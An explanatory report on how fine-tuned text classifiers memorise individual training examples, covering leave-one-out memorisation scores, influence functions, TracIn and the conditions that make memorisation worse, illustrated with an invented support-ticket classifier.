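# Memorisation of training examples in text classifiers, and the short phrases that reveal it

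## What does it mean for a text classifier to memorise a training example?

A text classifier is a computer model that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. Spam filters are a familiar example, and other classifiers sort news stories by topic or film reviews by whether the critic liked the film. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the rating of support tickets by urgency as a typical use. Developers train a classifier on texts that people have already labelled, adjusting the model until its labels mostly agree with theirs. They want it to label new text well, but the finished model can also hold traces of particular training texts, such as the fact that one odd review was labelled negative, or a link between one customer's turn of phrase and one label. Researchers call this memorisation. It matters for privacy, since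 training texts often contain things their writers did not mean to publish, and for accuracy, which it can help or harm.

In an invented example used throughout, a company that looks after office buildings trains a classifier on a few thousand support tickets, half marked "urgent" and half "routine". Three of the tickets come from a tenant who sent the same complaint three times with small changes, and the staff marked all three urgent. Each contains the words "lift stuck since the Tuesday inspection". After training, an engineer types only those six words into the classifier, and it returns "urgent". Whether this shows that the classifier has memorised the complaint depends on how the company trained it and on what "memorised" means.

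### How a classifier is trained

Most classifiers still follow the design described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). A tokeniser splits the ticket into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 in BERT), and puts a special classification token in front. An encoder, which is a neural network, then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the tokens on both sides of it. In the smaller version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers. The classification token's vector serves as a summary of the whole ticket.

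The encoder does not start from nothing. Its makers pretrain it on a large body of unlabelled text, which for BERT meant about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They hide 15% of the tokens at random and train the network to fill them in. The company with the tickets downloads the result and adds a classification head, a single layer of weights that turns the summary vector into one score per label. With two labels the head has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, next to about 110 million in the encoder. A function called softmax converts the scores $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

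$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Fine-tuning is the further training of this pretrained model on the labelled tickets. It lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for $N$ tickets $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

This formula depends only on the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. A ticket marked urgent adds about 0.01 to the sum if the classifier puts "urgent" at 99%, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%. One ticket at 1% therefore adds as much as about 460 tickets at 99%. Fine-tuning changes all the weights in both the encoder and the head. Once the classifier fits the ordinary tickets, most of the remaining loss comes from the few that don't fit the general pattern, so further training mostly goes into fitting those.

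Large language models have not displaced this approach. Park, Lee and Kang (2026) point out in *UltraBERT* that fine-tuned encoders have often matched much larger models on well-defined tasks at a fraction of the cost. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports the same pattern on four standard benchmarks, where fine-tuned encoders equalled or beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 using prompts alone.

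A developer can also turn a language model into a classifier. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) compares two ways of doing this on patent texts. The first adds a classification head to the vector of the last token, which serves as the summary of the text, as in BERT. A Llama model of about three billion parameters with this head did about as well as a BERT model already adapted to patents (0.860 against 0.854 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1), but it handled about two texts a second, while a modern encoder handled 93. The second gives the model the text with an instruction and trains it to write the label as its answer.

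In the second design, the developer can compute the loss on the label alone, as Yousefiramandi and Cooney did, or on the whole sequence, including the ticket, and this choice matters for memorisation. With the label-only loss, the model gets the same kind of training signal as an encoder. *Koa-decision* (2026), a system of this type, reduces the answer to a single token. With the whole-sequence loss, the company also trains the model to predict the words of its tenants' complaints, which makes the model a text generator as well as a classifier.

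### Why a classifier does not recite

A text generator learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so every word of a training text is at some point a target. After "lift stuck since the Tuesday", the target is "inspection". If the model has retained the passage, anyone who types the beginning may get the rest. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They fine-tuned generators on a million short sequences from each of six collections and counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. They excluded sequences that the model could reproduce before fine-tuning. For Pythia-1.4B, a generator with 1.4 billion parameters, the rate ranged from 0.015% on general web text to 4.6% on company emails, where repeated and templated passages seem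 to account for much of the memorisation.

A classifier outputs label probabilities rather than text. Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022) observed in *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification* that its training maximises the probability of a label given the text, and that nothing in this objective concerns how one word follows another. For the lift complaint, the only target is the label "urgent". The encoder was trained to fill in missing words, but that was on books and Wikipedia, before it was trained on any tickets.

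Language models and text classifiers differ more in what they predict than in how they work. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) note in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* that a language model is itself a classifier whose labels are the possible next tokens. It chooses among tens of thousands of labels, and to recite a fifty-token passage it must choose correctly fifty times in a row. The ticket classifier chooses once between two labels, so a coin flip would be right half the time. A long word-for-word match is therefore strong evidence of memorisation on its own, while a single correct label is very weak evidence.

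Even a long word-for-word match does not always show that a model has memorised a text. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, examined passages for which the Pythia generators, given 32 tokens, could produce the next 32 exactly. Most were texts that occur at least six times in the training data, such as software licences. Some were sequences that count upwards or repeat a phrase, which a model can continue correctly without having been trained on that text. The rest, rare text with no obvious pattern, made up about 11% of the total in the largest model and less than 5% in the smallest.

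An investigator has to test a classifier for memorisation indirectly. One way is to change a word in the ticket and see whether the probability of "urgent" moves. Elmahdy and colleagues studied whether label probabilities are enough to recover a missing word. Someone who has the model itself can also examine the vectors inside the network. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, trained a small second classifier on such vectors to tell training texts with falsified labels from the rest. Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, worked with language models of seven billion parameters. These models could write text, but the researchers did not test them for recitation, because that test is rarely applied to models whose task is to predict labels. They used membership inference,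 which judges from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training set.

### Labels, fragments and recited text

Researchers use "memorisation" to mean at least three different things, and much confusion comes from applying a result about one of them to another.

The mildest form of memorisation is memorising a label. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) informally defines a learning algorithm as memorising an example's label if a model trained with that example predicts the label, but a model trained on the same data without it probably would not. The memorisation score measures this difference. Unusual examples are likely to score highly, since nothing else in the data would supply their label. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews. Among the negative reviews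 with the highest estimated memorisation was one that praises the film's "tremendous promise" and "an intriguing and alluring premise" before criticising it. The two-word review "A mess" had an estimated score of zero. Dankers and Titov induced label memorisation by replacing the labels of 15% of the training texts with wrong ones in 12 classification tasks. They then fine-tuned four small language models until they fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, which no general rule about sentiment or topic could have produced.

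To fit a wrong label, though, a model has to distinguish the example from similar ones. If the staff mark one request for coffee beans as urgent by mistake, the classifier can tell it from the other requests for coffee beans only through details of its text. This leads to the second kind of memorisation, keeping a fragment of the example itself. Elmahdy and colleagues call this unintended memorisation when the retained material is unusual and irrelevant to the task, such as a tenant's phone number in a ticket about a lift.

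Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, distinguish memorising irrelevant details of an example from memorising its label, and show why training on labels alone can lead to the former. In one of their problems, each example is a string of $d$ bits, and each class fixes the values of a few positions while the rest are random. A learner with only one example of a class cannot tell the fixed positions from the random ones. They prove that any learner close to the best possible accuracy must, for most such examples, store an amount of information proportional to $d$, most of it useless. Feldman and colleagues later proved similar bounds for two-label problems and showed that the information required falls with more data. In the simplest case they study, it falls in proportion to $d/n$ for $n$ examples.

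These theorems about idealised data set a minimum on how much a model must store, but they don't establish whether anyone could extract it. The intuition still applies to the tickets. If only one complaint mentions a lift, the training data give no basis for deciding whether "stuck" or "Tuesday" made it urgent. Three near-copies that all say "Tuesday" don't help, because the bound falls with $n$ only as new examples vary in their irrelevant parts.

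The third kind of memorisation is reciting text, which only generative models can do. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys its definitions. Some require an exact copy, others accept a near-verbatim copy within a set edit distance, and others count a passage as memorised if some prompt can elicit it. The survey also lists a definition that works for classifiers, which is Feldman's idea of comparing a model trained with the example to one trained without it. Recitation rates do not carry over to classifiers. Pythia-1.4B recites 4.6% of a set of emails, but that figure does not show how many labels a classifier would memorise from the same emails, or how much of their wording it would keep.

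### One ticket, or a habit of the whole dataset

Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, distinguish example-level memorisation, where a network stores individual examples with their labels, from heuristic memorisation, where it relies on a shortcut that happens to correlate with a label across the training data. This report calls such a shortcut a dataset cue.

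They produced each kind of memorisation on purpose by training DistilBERT on film reviews. To create a cue, they selected reviews containing an adjective from a list and varied the share of training reviews in which a word like "good" or "great" came with the positive label and a word like "bad" or "awful" with the negative one. As that share grew, the model did worse on other reviews, where this pairing did not hold. To force example-level memorisation, they shuffled the labels of a fraction of the training reviews. Accuracy on correctly labelled reviews fell as that fraction grew.

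Both kinds of memorisation hurt accuracy, but they affected the network's neurons differently. In models that had picked up the cue, individual neurons' responses varied less from one review to the next, and pairs of neurons behaved more alike. Shuffled labels had the opposite effect, although in DistilBERT the responses of single neurons became clearly more varied only when a large share of the labels was random. Ranking the models by these measures agreed fairly well with ranking them by accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The measures are comparative, as their inventors acknowledge, so the investigator needs a model known to be sound or must already know which kind of memorisation to expect. The measures also describe a whole network, so they cannot establish why it answers one phrase as it does.

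Removing a training example is the clearest way to tell memorisation from reliance on a dataset cue. If a network has memorised a ticket, removing that ticket from the training set and retraining should change the answer. A dataset cue remains after any one ticket is removed, because hundreds of others contain it. The rest of this report therefore uses "memorisation" only for single examples or small groups of near-duplicates, and treats reliance on cues as the main rival explanation.

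The rival explanation is plausible for the lift complaint. If two hundred other urgent tickets contained the word "stuck" and hardly any routine ones did, the classifier would very likely return "urgent" for the six words even without the tenant's complaint in its training data.

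## How is the memorisation of one example measured?

Feldman turned the comparison between a classifier trained with a ticket and one trained without it into a formula. Take a dataset $S$ and the $i$-th example in it, with text $x_i$ and label $y_i$. Write $h_S$ for a model trained on the whole dataset, and $h_{S-i}$ for a model trained in the same way on everything except that example. The memorisation score is

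$$m_i = \Pr\big(h_S \text{ labels } x_i \text{ as } y_i\big) - \Pr\big(h_{S-i} \text{ labels } x_i \text{ as } y_i\big).$$

Both terms are probabilities because training is partly random. Two runs on the same tickets start with different random weights in the classification head and go through the tickets in different orders, so the resulting models can classify a borderline ticket differently.

A score near 1 means that the classifier gets the label right only if the example was in its training data. A score near 0 means that including the example made no difference, either because the classifier can learn the label from the rest of the data or because it gets the label wrong with or without the example. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when its score is above a fixed value such as 0.5. The average score over examples and random draws of the dataset equals the expected gap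 between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses this definition unchanged and describes it as a form of self-influence, because it measures an example's effect on the model's prediction for that same example. In this report, "self-influence" means only the gradient-based estimate of the score, which takes less computation.

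### Three copies of one complaint

Suppose the company trains 100 classifiers on all its tickets, and 92 of them label the lift complaint "urgent". It then deletes one of the complaint's three copies and trains another 100 classifiers, and 88 of these label the complaint "urgent". That copy's memorisation score is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. With 100 models in each group, chance alone produces differences of about that size, so an engineer would reasonably conclude that the classifier had not memorised the complaint.

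The company then deletes all three copies and trains 100 more classifiers. Only 41 label the complaint "urgent", so the group's score is 0.92 − 0.41 = 0.51. The classifier did depend on the complaint, but any two copies were enough to teach it the label. Deleting one copy at a time could not reveal this, because the other two stayed in the training data of the "without" models.

The group score also distinguishes memorisation from learning a cue that many examples share. If two hundred other urgent tickets contained the word "stuck", perhaps 90 of the last 100 classifiers would still have predicted "urgent", and the group score would have been 0.02.

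The same thing happens in real data. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied Feldman's idea to text generators of about 112 million parameters, replacing "gives the right label" with the share of next tokens predicted correctly. Among roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate in the training data, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). Pages produced from a template, such as stock-option notices that differ only in the company and the price, scored close to zero. Generators recite repeated passages more often, so tests that count recited text show the opposite pattern. A low memorisation score therefore doesn't show that a model has retained nothing from a repeated text.

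### Training on random subsets

Scoring every ticket by deletion takes a lot of computation. The company needs to train on the order of a hundred models without a given ticket to reduce the error of its score to about 0.1. That means about 300,000 training runs for 3,000 tickets, and millions for a dataset of 50,000 examples.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use the same set of models to score every example. They train a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the training data, so each example is missing from about 30% of the models. An example's score is the accuracy on it among models trained with it minus the accuracy among models trained without it. Feldman and Zhang used 2,000 models for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and 4,000 for two smaller image collections. Their error bound is roughly 0.05 for 2,000 models,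 however large the dataset.

The same models can also be tested on a text that was never in the training data. Feldman and Zhang define the influence of a training example on another text as how much more likely the models are to label that text correctly when the example was in training. The engineer's six words, "lift stuck since the Tuesday inspection", are such a text. If the company has already trained its few thousand models, it takes very little extra computation to run the phrase through each of them and compare the results from those trained with the complaint to those trained without it.

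The method has two weaknesses. It measures the effect of an example on a model trained with 70% of the data, which is close to Feldman's quantity but not the same. It also still gives low scores to examples that have copies. When one copy of the lift complaint is left out of a random 70%, both of the others are missing only 9% of the time. If 80 of 100 models classify the complaint as "urgent" when they have a single copy, the figures above give each copy a score of about 0.09. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on random quarters of the data, where both other copies are missing 56% of the time, and the same invented figures would give 0.25. Smaller subsets reveal memorisation of copied examples better, but the models studied have much less training data. If the company first finds the near-duplicates and includes or leaves out each group as a whole, the score returns to 0.51.

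The number of models needed depends on the purpose. Zhang and colleagues compared the rankings from separate sets of models and found that agreement was already levelling off at 96 models. Feldman and Zhang identified largely the same images as memorised when they used independent sets of 2,000 models, and similar images when they used different network designs of similar accuracy.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, once on all the data, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on each subset. This cut training time by a factor of 720, but only 38 training images scored above 0.25, against 18,099 with full retraining, so the method was useless for their purpose. It failed because the frozen layers had already learned from every image, including those left out of the subset. The equivalent for the ticket classifier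 would be to retrain only the 1,536 weights of the classification head on top of a fine-tuned encoder, which would probably fail for the same reason.

### Self-influence: estimating the score from one model

Zheng and Jiang estimated what would happen if training gave one example slightly less weight. They did this without retraining, using influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017.

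Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on an example $z = (x, y)$, and let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over all $n$ training examples. Training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that make $R$ as small as possible. Now lower the weight of $z$ by a small amount $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) - \epsilon L(z, \theta)$ instead. Setting $\epsilon = 1/n$ would remove $z$ completely. At the new minimum $\hat\theta + \Delta$ the slope is zero:

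$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) - \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta + \Delta) = 0.$$

The slope of $R$ was already zero at $\hat\theta$. For a small step $\Delta$ it changes to about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Dropping terms in $\epsilon^2$ leaves $H\Delta \approx \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$, and so

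$$\Delta \approx \epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

This is how far the weights move. To find what the move does to the probability $P(y \mid x)$ of the example's own label, multiply it by the gradient of that probability. Zheng and Jiang's score is the resulting fall in probability per unit of $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{M}(z) = -\nabla P(y \mid x; \hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

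Read from the right, the formula starts with the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a movement of the weights. The more tightly the other training examples constrain the weights in that direction, the higher the curvature and the smaller the movement. The gradient of the probability then converts the movement into a change in the label's probability. Copies of the lift complaint add curvature in the direction of its pull, so the formula underestimates how far the complaint is memorised, as leave-one-out scoring does.

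Each of the two gradients takes one backward pass through the network, but the Hessian is too large to compute in full. For an encoder with 110 million weights, it has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ entries, which would take up some 48 petabytes at four bytes an entry. Researchers instead approximate the Hessian's product with a gradient, or restrict the calculation to part of the network. Zheng and Jiang fine-tuned only the last two of DistilBERT's six layers and the classification head, and cut two of their three text datasets to 10,000 training examples. One advantage of the formula over counting the answers of retrained models is that it can be split up among the words of the example.

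These scores are on a different scale from Feldman's. The review with "tremendous promise" had the highest score among the negative reviews, 14.83, in a training set of 6,920. Removing one example corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/6{,}920$, so the formula, taken literally, predicts that deleting the review would lower the probability of its label by about 0.002. Feldman's threshold is a drop of 0.5. The scores can be used to rank examples, but not to count how many the classifier would mislabel if each were removed from training.

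One reason the predicted change can be so small is that the formula is local. With two labels, the predicted change is $P(1-P)^2$ times a term that depends on the inverse Hessian. The first factor is about 0.06 when the model gives the label a probability of 70%, and about 0.0001 when it gives 99%. Unless the inverse Hessian term is large enough to offset this drop, an example that the classifier has memorised thoroughly can score lower than one it does not yet fit well.

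### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, get round both the Hessian and this last problem by looking at the course of training instead of its end. Their method, TracIn, starts from a single training step. When training uses ticket $z$ with step size $\eta$, the weights move by $-\eta \nabla L(z)$, and the loss on any text $z'$ falls by about $\eta\, \nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z')$. Adding this up over every step that used $z$ gives the ticket's total contribution. Keeping the weights from every step is impractical, so Pruthi and colleagues use $k$ saved checkpoints $w_1, \dots, w_k$, which are copies of the weights at intervals during training:

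$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(w_i, z) \cdot \nabla L(w_i, z').$$

When $z'$ is $z$ itself, each term is the squared length of the example's gradient times the step size. A ticket gets a high score if its gradient stayed large through much of training. The method computes one gradient per example per checkpoint, and it doesn't require inverting a matrix or assuming that training reached a minimum. Checkpoints from the end of training add little because the gradients there are tiny, and Pruthi and colleagues advise choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily.

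TracIn also allows the effects of copies to be added up. In its idealised form, the contributions of all training examples to one text sum exactly to the total fall in that text's loss. An investigator can therefore add the shares of the three lift complaints, whereas deleting a single copy would show nothing. Pruthi and colleagues give this as an advantage over influence functions. But a contribution to training does not show that the classifier depended on the example. The two hundred tickets with "stuck" would get shares too, and a ticket can have a sizeable share even though the classifier would have learned the ticket's label without it.

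The idealised form assumes that each step uses a single example and plain gradient descent, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes as unrealistic. Real training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide a batch's effect among its examples. Relying on a selection of checkpoints is a further approximation, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns may make the estimates less accurate.

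### How far to trust the estimates

Retraining without the example shows whether the estimate was right. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, did this for networks trained on flower measurements and images. They compared the estimated and actual rankings of training examples by influence on test examples, rather than by self-influence. The rank correlation was 0.87 for a small network with 2,600 weights trained on handwritten digits, 0.22 for a ResNet-50 on the same task, and below 0.15 on ImageNet. Training without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, cut the correlation for a tiny one-layer network from 0.97 to 0.51.

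Part of the mismatch between the estimates and the "true" values came from the retraining. When Basu and colleagues continued training their ImageNet model on all the images for two more passes, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. A change that large can hide the effect of removing one photograph out of 1.2 million, so the "true" values were themselves noisy.

The derivation also explains some of the failures, because it assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the Hessian can be inverted, and neither usually holds for large networks. Researchers fix the second problem by adding a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal, which is called damping. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) proves that the damped formula, with a standard approximation to the Hessian, is the exact answer to a different problem. As *Studying Large Language Model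 Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes it, that problem is to start from the finished model and change its loss on the example, with a penalty for moving the weights or changing the model's outputs. For the lift complaint, this measures how easily the finished classifier could forget the ticket, not how a classifier trained without the ticket would label it. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) identifies incomplete training and starting from the finished weights as two large sources of error.

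Memorisation scores may also be hard to repeat. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) reports that the scores of every method tested changed drastically with the random seed, data order or batch size, and that leave-one-out retraining and influence functions were the most sensitive to the seed.

Self-influence is more stable between training runs than influence between different examples. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) reports a test that changed all three of these factors at once, for one model fine-tuned to answer questions and another trained to translate. The rank correlation of self-influence between runs was 0.87 to 0.94 with TracIn and 0.73 to 0.78 with an approximate influence function, compared with less than 0.07 in the 2021 tests. The runs agreed less about which examples ranked highest. For the translation model, only 41% of the examples that the influence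 function put in the top tenth were the same in both runs. Zheng and Jiang got correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between three seeds on film reviews, the closest of these results to the ticket classifier. Their runs shared the same frozen lower layers, which must have helped.

An estimate must be stable in this way to be accurate, but it can also give the same wrong ranking every time. None of these correlations is between self-influence in a text classifier and the result of retraining.

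More recent work on text generators supports this. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without all the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern. They took the test cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highest. On average they did, but individual results varied widely. For one pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences were of the right kind. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% were, whereas an ordinary keyword search got 100%. Many of the wrong hits were related, like "the boy hurt his knee". The weakest of the three methods they compared was a simple relative of TracIn that uses only the final checkpoint.

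One way to handle the randomness of training is to build it into the measurement. *f-INE* (2025) treats influence as a hypothesis test, and its scores varied 64% less across three training runs than those of an earlier method, LESS. Scores can also be manipulated deliberately. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) showed in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* that someone who can only query an image classifier can construct inputs that get high memorisation scores, which matters if anyone pays for data according to such scores.

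### Planting examples that the model must memorise

Retraining thousands of models takes too much compute, and the estimates that need less are uncertain. Researchers therefore often mislabel some training examples deliberately, as Dankers and Titov did, so that they know which examples a classifier must memorise to fit the training data. If the classifier fits the wrong label on a ticket requesting coffee beans, although the rest of the data clearly point to "routine", researchers can infer without retraining that the ticket's memorisation score must be close to 1.

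Pruthi and colleagues used the same approach to compare TracIn with other methods. They trained an image classifier on correct data, changed the labels of 10% of the images to the wrong label to which the model gave the highest probability, and trained again. When they sorted the training set by TracIn self-influence, the first fifth contained more than 80% of the altered images, compared with less than half for influence functions and for a third method. All three methods used only the last layer of the network, which held little of the memorisation in Feldman and Zhang's experiments.

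Altering labels provides known answers to test a method against, but makes the test less realistic. The altered labels lowered the classifier's accuracy on new images from 93.4% to 87.0%, although it fitted 99.6% of the training labels. Feldman observes that most benchmark datasets have few wrong labels, and that these are mostly on unusual examples. Random flipping puts wrong labels on ordinary examples, where they contradict dozens of similar texts and produce a large loss that almost any method will detect. A method that finds flipped requests for coffee beans may still miss the lift complaint, which has the right label and is unusual only in its wording.

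## Which examples are memorised, under what conditions, and where in the network?

### Texts that pull against their label

Flipping labels forces a classifier to memorise examples that the researcher has picked. Zheng and Jiang ranked the training examples of three ordinary tasks by self-influence to find out which ones a classifier memorises in unaltered data. The tasks were to judge whether a film review is positive or negative (SST-2), whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first (SNLI), and which of ten topics a question and its answers belong to (Yahoo! Answers).

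SST-2 has a sentiment label for each phrase in a review as well as for the whole review. Zheng and Jiang used the phrase labels to measure how typical a review is, on the assumption that a typical negative review contains few positive phrases and a typical positive one contains many. The average share of positive phrases was:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 10% most memorised | 35.80% | 74.00% |
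| All | 23.24% | 86.39% |
| 10% least memorised | 14.92% | 94.52% |

In both classes, the most memorised reviews contain the most phrases that point to the wrong label. These reviews are unusual but not extreme. More than three quarters of all negative reviews have at most 35.73% positive phrases, so the average highly memorised one falls near the lower end of the most positive quarter. The examples that Zheng and Jiang print fit this pattern. One of the top-ranked positive reviews uses negative phrases as praise, calling a film fascinating "because there is no clear-cut hero and no all-out villain". Reviews with a memorisation score of zero mostly state their verdict directly.

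SNLI has no phrase labels, so Zheng and Jiang read the top-ranked pairs themselves. Among pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, those with the highest memorisation scores often depended on a rare pair of synonyms. In one, a man plays a "keyboard" in the first sentence and a "piano" in the second, two words that occur together only twice in the training data. Another depends on "iPod" and "mp3 player", which occur together once. Pairs with no such link were memorised when nothing in them clearly conflicted, while pairs with an obvious clash, such as "bicycle" and "motorcycle", scored zero. They did not try to judge typicality for Yahoo! Answers because the texts are long.

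The measure may explain some of this pattern, because self-influence can rank a firmly memorised text below one that is still ambiguous to the model, such as a review full of mixed phrases.

Dentan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a measure based on retraining. They fine-tuned language models to answer multiple-choice questions, computing the loss only on the answer, and trained 100 further models on different parts of the data. They used these to run LiRA, a membership inference test that compares a model's behaviour on an example with that of models trained with and without it. They counted an example as memorised if, according to the test, it was at least 55 times more likely to be a training example than not. By this measure, Llama 2 had memorised 2.8% of the examples from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, after a single pass through the data.

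They also tried to predict these examples early. They paused training once the median loss had fallen by 95%, which happened 20 to 40% of the way through the pass, and measured how well each example's vector inside the network matched its label. Flagging the poor matches caught 65.8% of the examples that the finished model went on to memorise, and wrongly flagged 23.3% of the others. In practice, most of the flagged examples would be false alarms. If the company's classifier memorised 84 of 3,000 tickets (2.8%), the method would correctly flag about 55 of them and wrongly flag about 680 others.

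They also tested a simpler score, which measures how far an example's vector lies from the bulk of the data, but it did little better than chance. Odd text is apparently not enough for an example to be memorised; the label has to be hard to work out from the text. The lift complaint meets that condition, since only 41 of the 100 invented classifiers trained without any copy of it answered "urgent". If 95 of them had, a classifier would have been unlikely to memorise the complaint, despite its peculiar wording.

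Recitation by text generators follows a different rule. Borkar and colleagues could predict from the pretrained model alone which sequences a generator would recite after fine-tuning, and the best predictors were mostly measures of how easily the model fits a sequence. Some recited sequences had a low loss before fine-tuning, and others reached one after a single training step. Recited sequences were hardest to predict when their loss started high and fell slowly. A generator presumably learns to recite a passage sooner when the passage is already partly predictable. A list of the tickets a generator recites would therefore be a poor guide to which tickets' labels a classifier memorises.

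### When memorisation sets in

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, followed BERT through fine-tuning on named-entity recognition. This task classifies words rather than whole texts, labelling each word as part of a person's name, a place name and so on, or as no name at all. They scrambled up to half of the training labels and saw three phases. In the first, which they call fitting, performance rose quickly on both the training sentences and held-out ones. In the settling phase, little changed for several epochs (passes through the training data), and BERT kept predicting the right labels even for mislabelled words. In the last phase it began to fit the wrong labels, and performance on held-out sentences fell.

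The settling phase was shorter when more labels were wrong, but it still left ample time to stop training before memorisation began. With 30% of labels scrambled, a model stopped in that phase lost only 0.9% of its held-out performance. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later encoders, went through the same phases. A BERT with random starting weights had no settling phase, and its accuracy on the scrambled labels climbed throughout training, so Tänzer and colleagues attribute the delay in memorisation to pretraining.

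The delay also makes it possible to find bad labels with little extra computation. Tänzer and colleagues stopped training after four epochs, split the words into two groups by their loss, and identified the scrambled labels with an F1 of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on how many there were. The same method would probably pick out the request for coffee beans that the staff marked urgent by mistake. It would also pick out hard tickets with correct labels, and the engineer could not tell the two kinds apart from their loss alone.

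Language models trained on arithmetic show the same order of events. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports this for models trained on sums, some of which had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct answers to nearly all of the sums with wrong answers, although the training data contained only the wrong ones. They switched to the wrong answers later.

This order does not always hold. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), also using arithmetic tasks, found that models fitted the wrong labels before the right ones, in both small and large networks. The paper's explanation is that each training step used the whole dataset, and that a wrong label can then contribute a stronger gradient than a right one. Classifiers normally train on small batches and start from a pretrained encoder, so the three phases are the better guide to the ticket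 classifier.

BERT can fit the training examples of a rare class without learning to recognise that class in new text. Tänzer and colleagues reduced the number of training sentences with place names and found that BERT needed at least 25 of them before it began to label places in new text, and about 100 before its performance levelled off. On a biomedical dataset, the minimum was almost 50. When only a few such sentences remained, BERT still did almost as well on them, and it fitted them earlier in training than when there were more. The researchers did not compute memorisation scores, but a model that gets a sentence right in training and misses the same kind of name elsewhere has most likely memorised the sentence.

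### Training length, data size and learning rate

The most systematic study of what makes memorisation worse, *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is on text generators. It fine-tuned mostly Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as groundwork for a new penalty against memorisation. One of its three tasks comes close to classification. Each prompt contains a medical case and an invented patient identifier, and the model is trained to predict only the diagnosis, typically six tokens long. After training, the model is given the identifier without the case. The identifier occurs in one training example and has no medical meaning, so a model that still produces the right diagnosis must have memorised the link. The engineer who types six words from the lift complaint is running a similar test, except that "stuck" and "lift" have meaning.

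They scored memorisation partly by splitting the data in half, training a model on each half, and comparing the log-probabilities the two models gave the sensitive words. Averaged over many random splits, the difference equals Feldman's comparison of models trained with and without an example, applied to log-probabilities.

Longer training greatly increased memorisation. It kept growing after the epoch with the lowest loss on held-out data, where a careful developer would stop, and levelled off after about ten times as many epochs. In a second task, the model had to fill in details of invented job applicants, including codes that it could not always work out from the file. Over 35 configurations, when training stopped at the lowest held-out loss, the model made a training applicant's codes 2.6 times as probable as an unseen applicant's. After longer training, the ratio was 112.

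Memorisation was worse with small datasets. After long training, the same ratio was about 5,500 with 20 applicants in the training set and 2.7 with 2,198. The paper attributes this to each example's larger share of the updates and to there being less shared structure to learn. Extra training passes don't seem to be the general explanation, because small sets got more passes before the held-out loss bottomed out in only one of the four sets of runs checked.

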